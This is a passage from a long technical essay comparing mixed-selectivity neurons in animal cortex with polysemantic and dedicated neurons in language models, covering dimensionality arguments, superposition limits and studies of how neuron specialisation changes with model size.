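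A more interesting explanation of the difference is that the tasks made different demands. To sort colours into two categories, a monkey has to treat many colours as the same, and a prefrontal population that represents only the category will have few dimensions. In the memory task, by contrast, the monkey needed to keep every pair of objects distinct. Fusi and colleagues' theory allows for this, since it holds that low dimensionality is better when only one variable matters.

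Learning can change responses in the same area from randomly mixed to selective. In an experiment published in June 2026, neuroscientists recorded from the prefrontal cortex of macaques learning an "exclusive or" rule from scratch, the same type of rule as the matching rule for the four pictures. At first the responses were high-dimensional, nonlinear and randomly mixed. As the monkeys learned, the responses became low-dimensional and selective for the rule. Once the monkeys had applied the rule to new stimuli, the responses no longer depended on which stimuli were used.

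This sequence helps reconcile the two sides. Random mixing is useful while the animal is searching for a rule, because only the readout has to change. Once the animal knows which rule matters, neurons can become selective for it. The bottom neuron in the earlier table is a mixed colour and shape neuron before learning and a dedicated "match" neuron afterwards. High dimensionality may therefore reflect uncertainty about what will be useful as much as it reflects capability.

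### Concept cells in the human brain

The most specialized neurons in the literature are concept cells, which respond to one person, place or thing however it appears. *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga et al., 2005) reports recordings from eight people with epilepsy, whose doctors had implanted electrodes in the medial temporal lobe to locate the source of their seizures. This region includes the hippocampus and is important for memory. The electrodes picked up 993 units, each a single neuron or a few neurons that the electrode couldn't separate.

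In the first session, patients saw an average of about 94 pictures. The researchers noted which ones produced a response and later showed the patients several views of the same people and objects. Of the 993 units, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 of those responded to different views of a particular person, animal, object or landmark. One unit responded to pictures of Jennifer Aniston alone but not to pictures of her with Brad Pitt. Another responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her written name.

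About 5% of the units behaved like concept cells. But 94 pictures are a tiny sample of what a person can recognise. If a cell responds to one picture and not to the other 93, we can be 95% confident only that it responds to less than about 3% of the things that person can recognise. For someone who knows 10,000 people, places and objects, that could be as many as about 300.

Quian Quiroga and colleagues accept this point. In *Sparse but not 'Grandmother-cell' coding in the medial temporal lobe* (2008), they estimated that a typical cell responds to roughly half a percent of the things a person knows. For someone who knows between 10,000 and 30,000 things, that is about 50 to 150. If such a cell has a 0.5% chance of responding to each of 94 unrelated pictures, and it responds to at least one, there is an almost 80% chance that it responds to exactly one, so a cell that responds to 50 or more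 things would usually appear to respond to only one.

The model in *Universal principles justify the existence of concept cells* makes the dependence on the number of stimuli explicit. The probability that a neuron that has learned one stimulus stays silent for all the others is

S = pᴸ⁻¹

where L is the number of stimuli and p is the probability that the neuron stays silent for any one of the others. With p = 0.995, S is 63% for 94 stimuli and practically zero for 10,000.

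The same model also explains how much more selective neurons could exist. In it, p approaches 1 very quickly as a neuron receives more inputs, approximately as

p ≈ Φ(δ√n)

where n is the number of inputs, δ is a constant and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For an even chance of responding to only one stimulus, a neuron that faces 10,000 stimuli needs only about 2.4 times as many inputs as one that faces 94. So cells dedicated to a single concept are possible in principle, but the recordings are too short to identify them.

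Whether a concept cell's preferred stimuli are related matters as much as how many it has. Some cells in the original recordings responded to two people or objects, and these were often related. In *Rapid Encoding of New Memories by Individual Neurons in the Human Brain*, Ison and colleagues (2015) showed patients pictures of a person and a landmark together. Within a few trials, many cells that had responded to only one of the two began to respond to the other, but not to unrelated pictures. These cells have more than one preferred stimulus, but an interpretability researcher might still call them dedicated to a memory or a group of associated things. The image-classifier neuron that responded to lipstick and wild boars is different because those stimuli have no obvious connection.

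### How common each kind of neuron is

Outside the primary sensory areas, studies usually find mixed selectivity. It appears in monkeys' prefrontal and parietal cortex, in rats' parietal cortex and in most of the mouse regions that had enough neurons to test. Specialised cells also exist, and some, such as the orbitofrontal groups and the concept cells, respond to more than simple sensory features. Specialised cells seem to be a minority, but nobody can reliably estimate their proportion, because the count depends on which variables the experimenter includes.

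None of these studies compares a more capable brain with a less capable one. The closest they come is comparing sensory and cognitive areas of the same brain, but these areas differ in their inputs and their position in the hierarchy as well as in their flexibility. The mouse gradient is therefore better evidence about where in a network to expect mixed neurons than about how mixing changes as a network grows.

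## Whether high dimensionality requires mixed neurons

The prefrontal neurons that gave the monkeys' population its 24 dimensions were mostly broad, irregular mixtures. But dimensionality is a property of a whole population, and populations of very different neurons can have the same dimensionality, so this finding doesn't show that a flexible network needs neurons that serve many purposes.

### Twenty-four dimensions from dedicated neurons

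The memory task has 24 conditions (two kinds of test, four first objects and three remaining second objects), so each neuron's average responses form a list of 24 numbers. A linear readout takes a weighted sum of the neurons' lists and adds a constant for its threshold. The dimensionality is the number of linearly independent lists, counting the constant as a list with the same number for every condition.

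If a neuron is selective only for the kind of test, its list contains just two different numbers. Every such list is a constant plus some multiple of a single pattern (1 for recall, 0 for recognition), so all the test neurons together add one dimension. A neuron selective for the first object can have four different numbers in its list, which amounts to a constant plus a mixture of three patterns. The second object can also be any of the four, though never the same as the first, so neurons selective for it add three more dimensions. The total is

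1 + 1 + 3 + 3 = 8

however many pure neurons the population contains. Linear mixed neurons don't raise it, because the readout can already build their lists from those of the pure neurons.

The other 16 dimensions depend on combinations of the variables, so only neurons with nonlinear mixed selectivity can supply any of them. The 12 ordered pairs of objects allow 12 dimensions. The constant and the two objects taken separately account for seven of these, and the remaining five depend on how the objects are paired. Combining the kind of test with the first object or with the second adds three dimensions each, and the last five depend on all three variables at once.

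This mathematical result doesn't specify what the nonlinear neurons look like. Suppose a population has 24 conjunction neurons, each of which fires for only one condition, such as "A first, C second, recall". Each neuron's list has a single 1, in a different place from all the others, so no weighted sum of the other lists can reproduce it. The population therefore has all 24 dimensions. A readout can also implement any rule with a weight of 1 for each condition that calls for a response, 0 for the rest, and a threshold of ½.

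Random mixtures can also reach 24 dimensions, but they need just as many neurons. Each neuron has only one list of responses, so it can add at most one dimension, whatever it responds to. Either kind of population therefore needs at least 24 neurons, or 23 if the threshold supplies a dimension. Seven pure neurons and 16 well-chosen conjunction neurons would then be enough, and an interpretability researcher would call all of them dedicated.

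Rigotti and colleagues' measurements ruled out this alternative only for their own monkeys. In other animals and tasks, the cortex does seem to use conjunction neurons. In *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons*, mice had to combine a remembered cue with what they currently saw to choose whether to turn left or right, another version of the matching rule. Some neurons in visual, parietal and retrosplenial cortex were active on only one type of trial, and a relatively small number of them accurately represented the direction of the reward.

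Fusi and colleagues write that the activity of an individual mixed neuron "doesn't mean anything by itself". This is true of the broadly mixed neurons in the monkeys, but if a neuron fires on only one type of trial, its firing is enough to identify that type.

### A million combinations, of which few occur

Mixing has an advantage when nobody knows in advance which conditions will matter. Twenty yes-or-no variables have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, too many for each to have its own neuron. Suppose an animal will encounter only 500 of these combinations, but its brain can't predict which ones and has 1,000 neurons to represent them.

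If each neuron fires for one combination picked at random, the expected number that ever fire is 1,000 × 500 / 1,048,576, or about 0.5. The chance that none of the 1,000 neurons fires during the animal's life is 62%. If each neuron instead applies a smooth nonlinear function to a random weighted sum of the 20 variables, about 500 neurons are enough to give the 500 conditions their full dimensionality, whichever 500 they are. Noise raises this number because some conditions will produce very similar responses. By Cover's count, about 250 neurons would be enough for half of all possible rules.

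So the number of random mixed neurons a brain needs depends on how many conditions occur, whereas the number of conjunction neurons it must set up in advance depends on how many conditions are possible. *Sensory encoding and memory in the mushroom body* makes a similar point about fruit flies, which learn smells using about 2,000 neurons called Kenyon cells. If each odour activated a single cell, the fly could represent only about 2,000 odours, and it would miss an odour whenever that odour's cell failed to respond.

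But a network that learns doesn't have to set up its neurons in advance. Once the 500 conditions have occurred, learning could dedicate a neuron to each, using no more neurons than the random scheme. It will often need far fewer. If the right behaviour depends only on whether the third and seventh variables agree, the network needs only those two variables and one neuron that fires when both are "yes". Random mixing helps when the task isn't known in advance, so a network that can shape its neurons to the task needs it less.

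The hippocampus model in *Hippocampal Neurogenesis Reduces the Dimensionality of Sparsely Coded Representations* gives some support to this. At first, it distinguished contexts best when around 10–15% of its granule cells were active. Replacing some of the cells with new ones each day, as real hippocampi do, improved performance at every activity level and lowered the best level to around 4–5%. This improvement in memory came with lower dimensionality. But a cell that responds to fewer inputs isn't necessarily dedicated, since those inputs may have nothing in common.

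The experiment in which macaques learned an "exclusive or" rule is more direct. Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, recorded 376 neurons while the monkeys learned which combinations of colour and shape came before a reward. As the monkeys learned, the colour, the shape and an irrelevant difference in width became harder to decode from the neurons' activity, but the combination that mattered did not.

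Wójcik and colleagues also trained artificial feed-forward networks on the same rule by backpropagation, with a penalty on activity. The networks ended up with neurons selective for the rule and little else. In simulation, a population of such neurons needed fewer units than a randomly mixed one for a stable readout of the rule, and it resisted noise better. We should expect these results if learning can produce dedicated neurons for what a task requires. But only one rule mattered in these experiments, and a network that must follow thousands of rules might not have enough neurons to dedicate to them.

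### Telling conditions apart and treating them alike

A readout often needs to respond the same way to slightly different inputs, because the difference is noise or is irrelevant to the task. Random mixing can interfere with this. We can see how in a model that codes the 20 variables as +1 and −1, gives each neuron random weights from a normal distribution, and has the neuron fire when its weighted sum passes a threshold. Raising the threshold makes each neuron respond to fewer combinations of values.

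The table gives the overlap between two inputs, meaning the share of neurons active for one that are also active for the other.

| Combinations that activate each neuron | Overlap when one variable differs | Overlap when ten variables differ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 86% | 50% |
| 10% | 69% | 10% |
| 1% | 54% | 1% |

When the overlap is large, whatever a readout learns about one input carries over to the other. That helps if the variable that changed is irrelevant and hurts if it is crucial. If each neuron fires for only one combination of all 20 variables, the responses to different combinations don't overlap, so the readout must learn each combination separately.

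Barak, Rigotti and Fusi (2013) analysed this trade-off in *The sparseness of mixed selectivity neurons controls the generalization–discrimination trade-off*. In their model, neurons mix sources of information through random connections, and the readout must tell similar inputs apart while responding consistently to noisy versions of the same input. In all the realistic situations they examined, the readout worked best when each neuron responded to about 10% of inputs.

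This figure depends on the task. *Task-dependent optimal representations for cerebellar learning* finds that sparse activity is best for sorting inputs into random categories, where similar inputs often need different answers. When the answer changes smoothly with the input, denser activity can be better. Two populations with similar dimensionality may learn the same task at different speeds because their activity levels suit different kinds of rules.

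Responding to 10% of inputs also doesn't make a neuron polysemantic. A neuron that detects one combination of three binary variables and ignores the other 17 fires for one combination in eight, or 12.5%. This is close to the best activity level in Barak and colleagues' model, and a person could describe what the neuron detects in a short phrase.

Reducing dimensionality can help even when all the information seems relevant. Fusi and colleagues describe two neurons that each respond to the sound reaching a different ear. To judge which sound is louder, a readout needs only the difference between the two responses. If it learns from six noisy examples, it may fit the noise and draw the boundary in the wrong place. Projecting the responses onto the difference first reduces the input to one number, which makes the problem much easier.

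Mixing can also make it harder to recover the individual things that a population encodes. Suppose that two equally noisy neurons respond to stimuli a and b with

r₁ = (1 − w)a + wb

r₂ = wa + (1 − w)b

When w is zero, each neuron responds to only one stimulus. As w grows, the two neurons' responses become more alike, and a decoder must amplify the small difference between them to recover the stimuli, which also amplifies the noise. The variance of the error in recovering either stimulus is 2.5 times its value at w = 0 when w is 0.25, and 13 times when w is 0.4. At 0.5 the neurons give the same response and no decoder can separate the stimuli.

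Orhan and Ma (2015) showed in *Neural population coding of multiple stimuli* that several common kinds of mixing in the cortex similarly reduce how accurately the stimuli can be decoded. The loss was usually greater than that from a large drop in response strength or a large rise in noise, and it increased with the number of stimuli. It was smaller when neurons mixed the stimuli in different ways, and some forms of mixing caused no loss. In the example, responses of 0.8a − 0.6b and 0.6a + 0.8b are thoroughly mixed, but a decoder recovers both stimuli as accurately as it would from dedicated neurons, because these responses are only a rotation of the originals.

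### Geometries between a plane and a tetrahedron

Suppose a readout is trained to tell red from blue using only circles. If the population contains colour and shape neurons, the readout will also work on squares, because the change from blue to red moves the population's response in the same direction for both shapes. Neuroscientists call this representation abstract. If each picture has its own conjunction neuron instead, the readout learns to use only the neurons for red circles and blue circles. Neither responds to squares, so the readout performs at chance on them. In the simulations by Wójcik and colleagues, readouts of a randomly mixed population also failed to transfer.

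The failure to generalise therefore comes from the shape of the whole representation. It affects perfectly interpretable conjunction neurons as well as random mixtures.

A population can fall between the two extremes. Let the colour neuron respond with ½ to red and −½ to blue, and the shape neuron with ½ to circles and −½ to squares. Add a "match" neuron that responds with ½g to red circles and blue squares and −½g to the other two, where g is its strength. A simple readout of colour, trained on circles, weights each neuron by the difference between its responses to the red circle and the blue circle. The table lists the gap between the readout's totals for red and blue.

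| Strength of match neuron (g) | Dimensionality | Rules available | Gap on circles | Gap on squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 14 | 1 | 1 |
| ½ | 3 | 16 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 3 | 16 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 16 | 5 | −3 |

With a match neuron of strength ½, a readout can implement all 16 rules, and a colour readout still transfers to squares. However, the match signal is only half as strong as the colour signal, so noise causes more mistakes on the matching rule. At strength 1, the four points form a regular tetrahedron, just as they do with four conjunction neurons, and transfer disappears. At strength 2, the colour readout assigns the squares the wrong colours. Wójcik and colleagues found this reversal in their model of neurons selective only for the rule, where readouts of colour and shape did worse than chance on new conditions.

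*The geometry of abstraction in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (Bernardi et al., 2020) reports an intermediate geometry in monkeys. The monkeys saw one of four pictures, and the correct response to each picture and whether it would bring a reward depended on which of two hidden contexts applied. In both brain areas, readouts of several variables, including the context, worked on conditions they had not been trained on. Linear readouts could also separate the conditions in many other ways, so the population's representation was abstract but not limited to the lowest possible dimensionality.

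These geometries don't show what single neurons do, since a rotation could mix every neuron without changing a number in the table. A neuron that adds two variables keeps the representation flat, just as a neuron dedicated to either variable does. Some neuroscientists even credit these linear mixed neurons with a role in generalisation. *Compositionality of social gaze in the prefrontal-amygdala circuits* reports a search for them in the basolateral amygdala and the anterior cingulate gyrus, chosen because those areas represented both the content and the state of social gaze in a form that transferred across conditions.

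Artificial networks can learn abstract geometries without being explicitly trained to. In *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, Johnston and Fusi (2023) gave networks inputs that entangled a few underlying variables nonlinearly, and trained them on many classification tasks that depended on those variables. As the number of tasks grew, the hidden layer came to represent the variables abstractly, and the networks could learn new tasks from few examples.

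This weakens what looked like the best reason to expect more mixing in more capable models, which was the variety of tasks they must handle. When many tasks depend on the same few variables, a network that finds those variables can solve all the tasks with fewer dimensions than it would need to keep every input distinct. But each of Johnston and Fusi's basic tasks divided the space of variables with a single flat boundary, so a representation of the variables alone was enough. If many tasks require matching or other interactions between variables, the network must add dimensions for those interactions. An abstract hidden layer can also consist entirely of mixed neurons, so their experiment doesn't settle whether the variables get their own neurons.

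### The same premises in a transformer

The case for mixed neurons in the cortex depends on facts about brains as well as on geometry. Transformers differ from brains in most of these respects, and some of the differences strengthen the case for mixed neurons while others weaken it.

| Premise for the cortex | Does it hold in a transformer? | Effect of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Linear readouts use the population | Yes, for one step at a time | Little by itself |
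| Few nonlinear stages follow | No | Less need for mixing in any one layer |
| Neurons mix their inputs randomly | Only before training | Fewer, more specific nonlinear neurons |
| Neurons are noisy | Hardly at all | Less need for mixing or for spare neurons |
| Activity uses scarce energy | Not in ordinary training | Less pressure to specialise |
| There are enough neurons for what the network must represent | Probably not | Some neurons must serve several features |

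A feed-forward neuron can act as a linear readout of neurons in earlier layers. But if a rule is out of its reach, the layers above can finish the job. With colour and shape values of 0 and 1, a single ReLU neuron computes

ReLU(colour + shape − 1)

which is 1 for the red circle and 0 for the other three pictures. The next layer can then implement the matching rule. Fusi and colleagues point out that the retina already contains all the information needed to recognise objects, but that only complex circuits such as the visual system can extract it. A transformer has dozens of blocks in which to do this kind of work. It needs nonlinear neurons somewhere, but no single layer has to make every possible rule available to the next.

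The transformer's architecture also reduces how much its neurons need to represent. Each block adds its output to the vector it receives, so a feature can travel from an early layer to a late one without any neuron in between representing it. Feed-forward neurons can therefore be used mainly to compute changes to the vector, whereas a cortical area between two others has to preserve the information it relays.

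Training also removes much of the reason for random mixing. *Mixed selectivity* cites Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, an early neural network in which a layer of random mixtures made inputs separable for a readout. Random mixing was useful there because only the readout learned, whereas backpropagation adjusts the mixing layer too. However, training begins from random weights, and *What Causes Polysemanticity?* showed that some accidental mixtures can survive it.

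A high-dimensional population helps an animal most when a new readout has to be trained on its neurons. A language model usually needs no new readout, because developers keep its weights fixed after training and it adapts to a new task through the text it is given. Developers do train a new readout when they fine-tune a model or train a classifier on its activity, though fine-tuning can also change the neurons.

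The near absence of noise in artificial networks undermines the reliability argument of Johnston and colleagues, though extra layers don't. The main objection to conjunction neurons in the fly also doesn't apply, because artificial neurons respond reliably. Without noise, a population can also get extra dimensions from tiny responses. In the match neuron example, a strength of 0.01 would then be enough for all 16 rules, as long as the readout could use weights about a hundred times larger. A network could therefore in principle be high-dimensional with almost perfectly pure neurons. Penalties on large weights make this less likely, as does interference between features in superposition, which disturbs a readout much as noise would.

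By contrast, without the energy penalty on activity that Wójcik and colleagues used, training does less to remove responses that the task doesn't need. More neurons can therefore stay mixed, though removing the penalty doesn't make mixed neurons better at the task.

The strongest reason to expect mixed neurons in a transformer is that it has too few neurons to give each feature its own, a shortage the cortical argument doesn't rely on. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) describes a network with far more features than neurons, and far more neurons than active features. Some neurons in such a network must be polysemantic, however well it is trained.

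This kind of mixing doesn't produce the high dimensionality that neuroscientists value. A layer of 10,000 neurons has at most 10,000 dimensions, so a million features can't vary independently within it. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate the problem by placing red, green and blue at equal angles in a plane. A dark red and a pale salmon then land on the same point, because equal amounts of the three colours cancel. The representation works only if at most two of the colours are present at once.

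They prove similar limits for large layers with a ReLU decoder. Ignoring constant factors, with 10,000 neurons and a million features, the decoder can identify which features are active in almost all inputs with up to about 700 active features. For it to work on every possible combination, the limit is about 100, even when the directions are spread as evenly as possible. Such a network mixes features because it has more features than neurons, and failing on some combinations does little harm because they rarely occur.

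Computing with features may take more neurons than storing them. Shi and colleagues report a proof by Adler and Shavit that, for certain families of sparse logical tasks, a fixed-depth network needs more width to be able to compute every task in the family than a layer needs to store the answers. So a feed-forward layer that can store its features as directions may still have too few neurons to compute each one separately.

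## Whether dedicated neurons become rarer as language models grow

A larger language model has more neurons but also learns more features, so growth could ease the shortage of neurons or make it worse. The measurements seem to conflict. Researchers who search for neurons that detect particular features often find more of them in larger models, but those who sample neurons at random find that the typical neuron becomes less specialised.

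### Searching for named features

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, searched seven Pythia models for neurons that detect any of more than 100 features. The models had between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and the features included the language of a text, parts of speech and the occupations of people. For each feature, the researchers trained linear classifiers that could use only a limited number of neurons. If a classifier with a single neuron does well, that neuron may be dedicated to the feature. They measured success with the F1 score,

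F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

where precision is the share of the classifier's detections that are correct and recall is the share of true cases that it detects.

On average, larger models needed fewer neurons to represent a feature, but this varied by feature. Only the larger models had single neurons that represented facts about people and some kinds of context well. The representation of parts of speech and compound words changed little with model size. For some of the simplest features of plain text, the smallest models seemed to have the best single neurons.

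Gurnee and colleagues suggest that this last group reflects neurons splitting into more specific ones. A small model might have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a large model has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and shouting on the internet. If one perfect neuron splits into three that each cover a third of the cases perfectly, the best single neuron has a precision of 1 and a recall of ⅓, so the F1 score falls from 1 to 0.5 even though there are more dedicated neurons.

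Their figures fit the earlier suggestion that silencing a French neuron does less damage in larger models because they have more such neurons. Silencing one raised the loss on French text by 8% in the smallest model and 0.2% in the largest, a 40-fold difference. The largest model also has about 43 times as many neurons in total (524,000 instead of 12,000), so we would expect roughly this difference if the number of French neurons had grown in proportion to the network and each contributed equally.

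Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, counted a simpler kind of dedicated neuron, one that detects one to five particular tokens. They studied OPT, a family of models from Meta with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. A neuron had to be active at least 95% of the time that its tokens appeared, and those tokens had to account for at least 95% of its activity. Most of the neurons they found detect variants of one word, such as "school", "School" and "schools".

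Larger models generally had more of these token detectors. The largest had 5,351, which together detected over 10,000 different tokens. But that model has about 2.4 million neurons, so the detectors make up about 0.2% of the total. The real number of dedicated neurons could be much higher, because a neuron dedicated to French text is active on thousands of tokens and would fail this test.

The two studies also found dedicated neurons in different parts of the network. Voita and colleagues found their token detectors in the first half of the layers. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons for languages and other kinds of context mainly in the middle layers, and thought that the first quarter of the layers relied most heavily on superposition. In those early layers, no single neuron reliably detected the phrase "social security", but the summed activity of three polysemantic neurons did. Both findings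 can be true of the same layers, because a model's vocabulary is limited enough for some tokens to have their own neurons, but there are far too many possible phrases for each to have one.

### Sampling neurons at random

Searching for neurons that match named features doesn't show how typical those neurons are. In OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) instead had GPT-4 write a short explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2. They scored each explanation by how well it predicted the neuron's activity. Just over 1,000 neurons, or about 0.3%, had explanations that scored at least 0.8. The method worked poorly on larger models, possibly because their later layers are harder to explain.

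These scores are a poor measure of the share of dedicated neurons. A neuron can score badly because it is polysemantic, because it represents something people have no word for, or because GPT-4 explained it badly. A high score isn't conclusive either. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested GPT-4's explanations of neurons in GPT-2 XL and found high error rates even among the most confident ones. Interventions on the neurons also gave little or no evidence that the model used them to represent the concepts in the explanations.

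The most direct evidence for a decline comes from Wang, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Towards Emergence*. They used a monosemanticity score that Wang and colleagues had introduced in their earlier paper. The score is

score = (z − mean)² / variance

where z is the neuron's value on the current input, and the mean and variance come from its values on other inputs. In other words, the score is the squared number of standard deviations between the neuron's current value and its average. The reasoning is that a monosemantic neuron is rarely active, because its feature is rare, but departs sharply from its average when the feature appears. Researchers can calculate the score during training without labelling any features.

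Wang and colleagues sampled 1,000 random neurons from each of six Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They ran the models on three collections of text, each with nine labels. The labels were human languages in one collection, programming languages in another and document sources in the third. For each neuron, they treated the label with the highest average score as the closest thing the neuron had to a feature of its own.

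They then compared the scores on that label with those on all inputs using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The statistic fell as the models grew, apart from an anomaly in the smallest model on programming languages. The average score on each neuron's best label also fell. Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models are less monosemantic.

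### Testing the monosemanticity score

If a neuron is either on or off, and p is the share of inputs that turn it on, its score is (1 − p)/p when it is on and p/(1 − p) when it is off. A neuron that is on for 1% of inputs scores 99 on those inputs, while one that is on for half of all inputs always scores 1. The score therefore measures how rarely a neuron is active, regardless of what activates it. A neuron that responds to lipstick in 0.5% of pictures and to wild boars in another 0.5% also scores 99 when it is on.

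The labels are meant to fill this gap by showing whether the high scores belong to one feature, but they can do this only for features that match the labels. Suppose a collection contains equal amounts of text in nine languages, and in each language a tenth of the text is medical and another tenth is legal. The table shows the two measures for four on-or-off neurons.

| The neuron responds to | Dedicated? | Average score on its best label | K-S statistic |
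|---|---|---|---|
| French text | Yes | 8 | 0.89 |
| French legal text | Yes | 8.9 | 0.09 |
| Medical text in any language | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| French and Greek text | No | 3.5 | 0.78 |

The neuron for French and Greek gets a much higher K-S statistic than the neuron for French legal text, although only the legal neuron is dedicated. The medical neuron gets the lowest possible result on both measures because its activity is unrelated to language. If larger models replace some general French neurons with neurons for particular kinds of French text, the K-S statistic will fall. The average score won't fall in that case, but it will if more neurons respond to topics that occur across languages, such as medicine. So a larger model could look less monosemantic on these measures while its neurons became more specialised.

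The number of labels is also fixed at nine while the number of neurons grows 43-fold. To devote the same share of its neurons to telling nine languages apart, the largest model would need 43 times as many such neurons as the smallest. A larger model seems more likely to use many of its extra neurons for something else. Because Wang and colleagues sampled 1,000 neurons regardless of model size, their results describe the typical neuron rather than the number of dedicated ones.

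They checked the score against the ten most selective neurons they could find with single-neuron classifiers. These neurons generally scored higher on their own features than on other inputs, and higher than randomly chosen neurons did. But the check only covers features that already had labels, so it can't show what happens to neurons that specialise in something else.

The choice of labels can matter a lot. In another test, Wang and colleagues took the highest scores in a layer and calculated what proportion came from inputs outside the neuron's best label. For the same top 1% of neurons in the 70-million-parameter model, the proportion was 5.2% for human languages, 21.8% for document sources and 67% for programming languages. The researchers acknowledge this dependence and say better collections of labelled features are needed.

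### Neurons that recur in separately trained models

Dedicated neurons should be easier to find if we don't have to name their features in advance. One way to search without named features is to look for neurons that behave alike in separately trained models. If a feature is important in ordinary text, several models may learn a neuron for it, whereas each model is likely to combine unrelated features in its own way. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* applied this idea to five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random starting weights, on the hypothesis that neurons common to several models are more likely to be monosemantic.

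Dravid and colleagues extended the approach to models of different families and sizes. They call the matching units Rosetta neurons. To find them, they ran two models of similar size on the same text, about 10 million tokens, and calculated the correlation between every neuron in one model and every neuron in the other. The models divide text into tokens differently, so the researchers first averaged each neuron's activity over stretches of text whose boundaries both models share. They counted two neurons as a match only if each had its highest correlation with the other.

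The comparison covered Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 models with roughly 100 million to 30 billion parameters. In every pairing of families, the number of Rosetta neurons grew as a power of the total number of neurons:

Rosetta neurons = c × Nᵅ

Here N is the average number of neurons in the two models, c is a constant that depends on the model families, and the exponent α was between about 0.5 and 0.7. The fits had an R² of around 0.99. Because α is positive but less than 1, larger models have more Rosetta neurons, but these make up a smaller share of the network. N rises from about 40,000 in the smallest models to 2 million in the largest.

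| Exponent | Growth in the number of Rosetta neurons | Their final share, relative to their starting share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 times | 14% |
| 0.6 | 10 times | 21% |
| 0.7 | 15 times | 31% |

At an exponent of 0.6, the number of Rosetta neurons grows about tenfold while their share falls to about a fifth of what it was.

Larger models offer more possible pairs, so some growth might come from chance matches. To test this, Dravid and colleagues looked for matches in untrained networks. They found few, and the number didn't rise steadily with size. When they shuffled the inputs for one of two trained models, so that they were comparing the neurons' activity on different text, only about 20 to 100 matches remained. The trend also held when they loosened the matching rule, and when they counted only neurons that recurred in three families.

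They found exponents in the same range for image models with 80 million to 5 billion parameters. These models' training tasks included matching pictures with captions and generating images, so the pattern isn't specific to predicting text.

### Why the number grows more slowly than the network

Dravid and colleagues explain the trend with a model of how a network divides its neurons among features. As in the toy models of superposition, they assume that a network represents more features than it has neurons and gives priority to the important ones. They also assume that the r-th most important feature has importance proportional to r^−β, with β greater than 1.

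Each feature also has an isolation score, sᵣ. To calculate it, take the neuron that represents the feature most cleanly and divide the variance that comes from the feature by the variance that comes from everything else. A score of 1 means that half the neuron's variance comes from the feature. The network chooses the scores to maximise

Σ wᵣ log(1 + sᵣ), subject to Σ sᵣ ≤ κN

where wᵣ is the feature's importance, N is the number of neurons and κ is a constant. The logarithm gives diminishing returns. If something reads the feature from this one neuron, the uncertainty that remains is proportional to 1/(1 + sᵣ). Raising the score from 0 to 1 halves the uncertainty, while raising it from 100 to 101 hardly changes it.

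At the best allocation, a little more isolation must be worth the same for every feature that has any. This means that wᵣ/(1 + sᵣ) is constant, so

sᵣ = (r₀/r)^β − 1

for features above some cutoff rank r₀, and zero for the rest. When we add up these scores, the total grows approximately as r₀^β. The total must also equal κN, so r₀ grows as N^(1/β). The number of features above any fixed level of isolation grows at the same rate. The measured exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 therefore correspond to values of β between 2 and about 1.4.

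For example, if β is 5/3, the exponent is 0.6. If a small network's cutoff is rank 100, a network with 50 times as many neurons has its cutoff at about rank 1,000.

| Rank of the feature | Isolation in the small network | Isolation in the large network |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | about 2,200 |
| 100 | 0 | 46 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0 |

The number of features with an isolation of at least 1 rises from about 66 to about 660. Features that already had clean neurons get cleaner ones, while features far down the list remain in superposition.

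The model also explains why these neurons should match between networks. Suppose two networks learn the same features, and each has a neuron for a given feature with isolation s. If the networks mix the other features into these neurons independently, the expected correlation between the two neurons is s/(1 + s). This is 0.5 when s is 1 and 0.98 when s is 45.

The number of dedicated neurons grows slowly because the most important features take up most of the new capacity. In the large network above, the top ten take about four-fifths of all the isolation. The slow growth depends on the assumption that making a neuron cleaner always brings some benefit, however clean it already is. If we put a fixed ceiling on isolation, the spare capacity would go to less important features, and the number of dedicated neurons would grow in proportion to the network. The earlier calculation using the thresholds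 of Scherlis and colleagues had such a ceiling, since no feature could use more than one dimension, and it gave a constant share of dedicated neurons when importance was proportional to 1/rank.

The model without a ceiling better fits the measured decline in share. But Dravid and colleagues didn't measure β separately, so the model's agreement with the measured exponent isn't an independent test. Their simulations recovered the predicted exponents, but because they had built the predicted isolation scores into the simulated neurons, this shows that the matching method can detect the pattern, not that training produces it. A better test is whether Rosetta neurons become cleaner as networks grow while the rest do not, which the model also predicts.

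### Shared neurons become more selective

Dravid and colleagues tested this prediction in language models by looking at how each neuron affects the output. They computed the similarity between the direction in which the neuron pushes the model and the direction for each token in the vocabulary. If a neuron strongly promotes or suppresses a few tokens and barely affects the rest, the distribution of these similarities has long tails. They measured the tails with excess kurtosis, which is zero for a normal distribution and high when a few values are extreme.

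Average excess kurtosis rose with model size for Rosetta neurons in Pythia, OPT and Qwen2.5, but stayed near zero for the others. This is fairly independent evidence, because the researchers chose the Rosetta neurons by when they were active, not by which tokens they affected. However, kurtosis doesn't measure whether the tokens a neuron affects are related. A neuron that promotes ten forms of one word has the same kurtosis as one that promotes five forms of each of two unrelated words by the same amounts.

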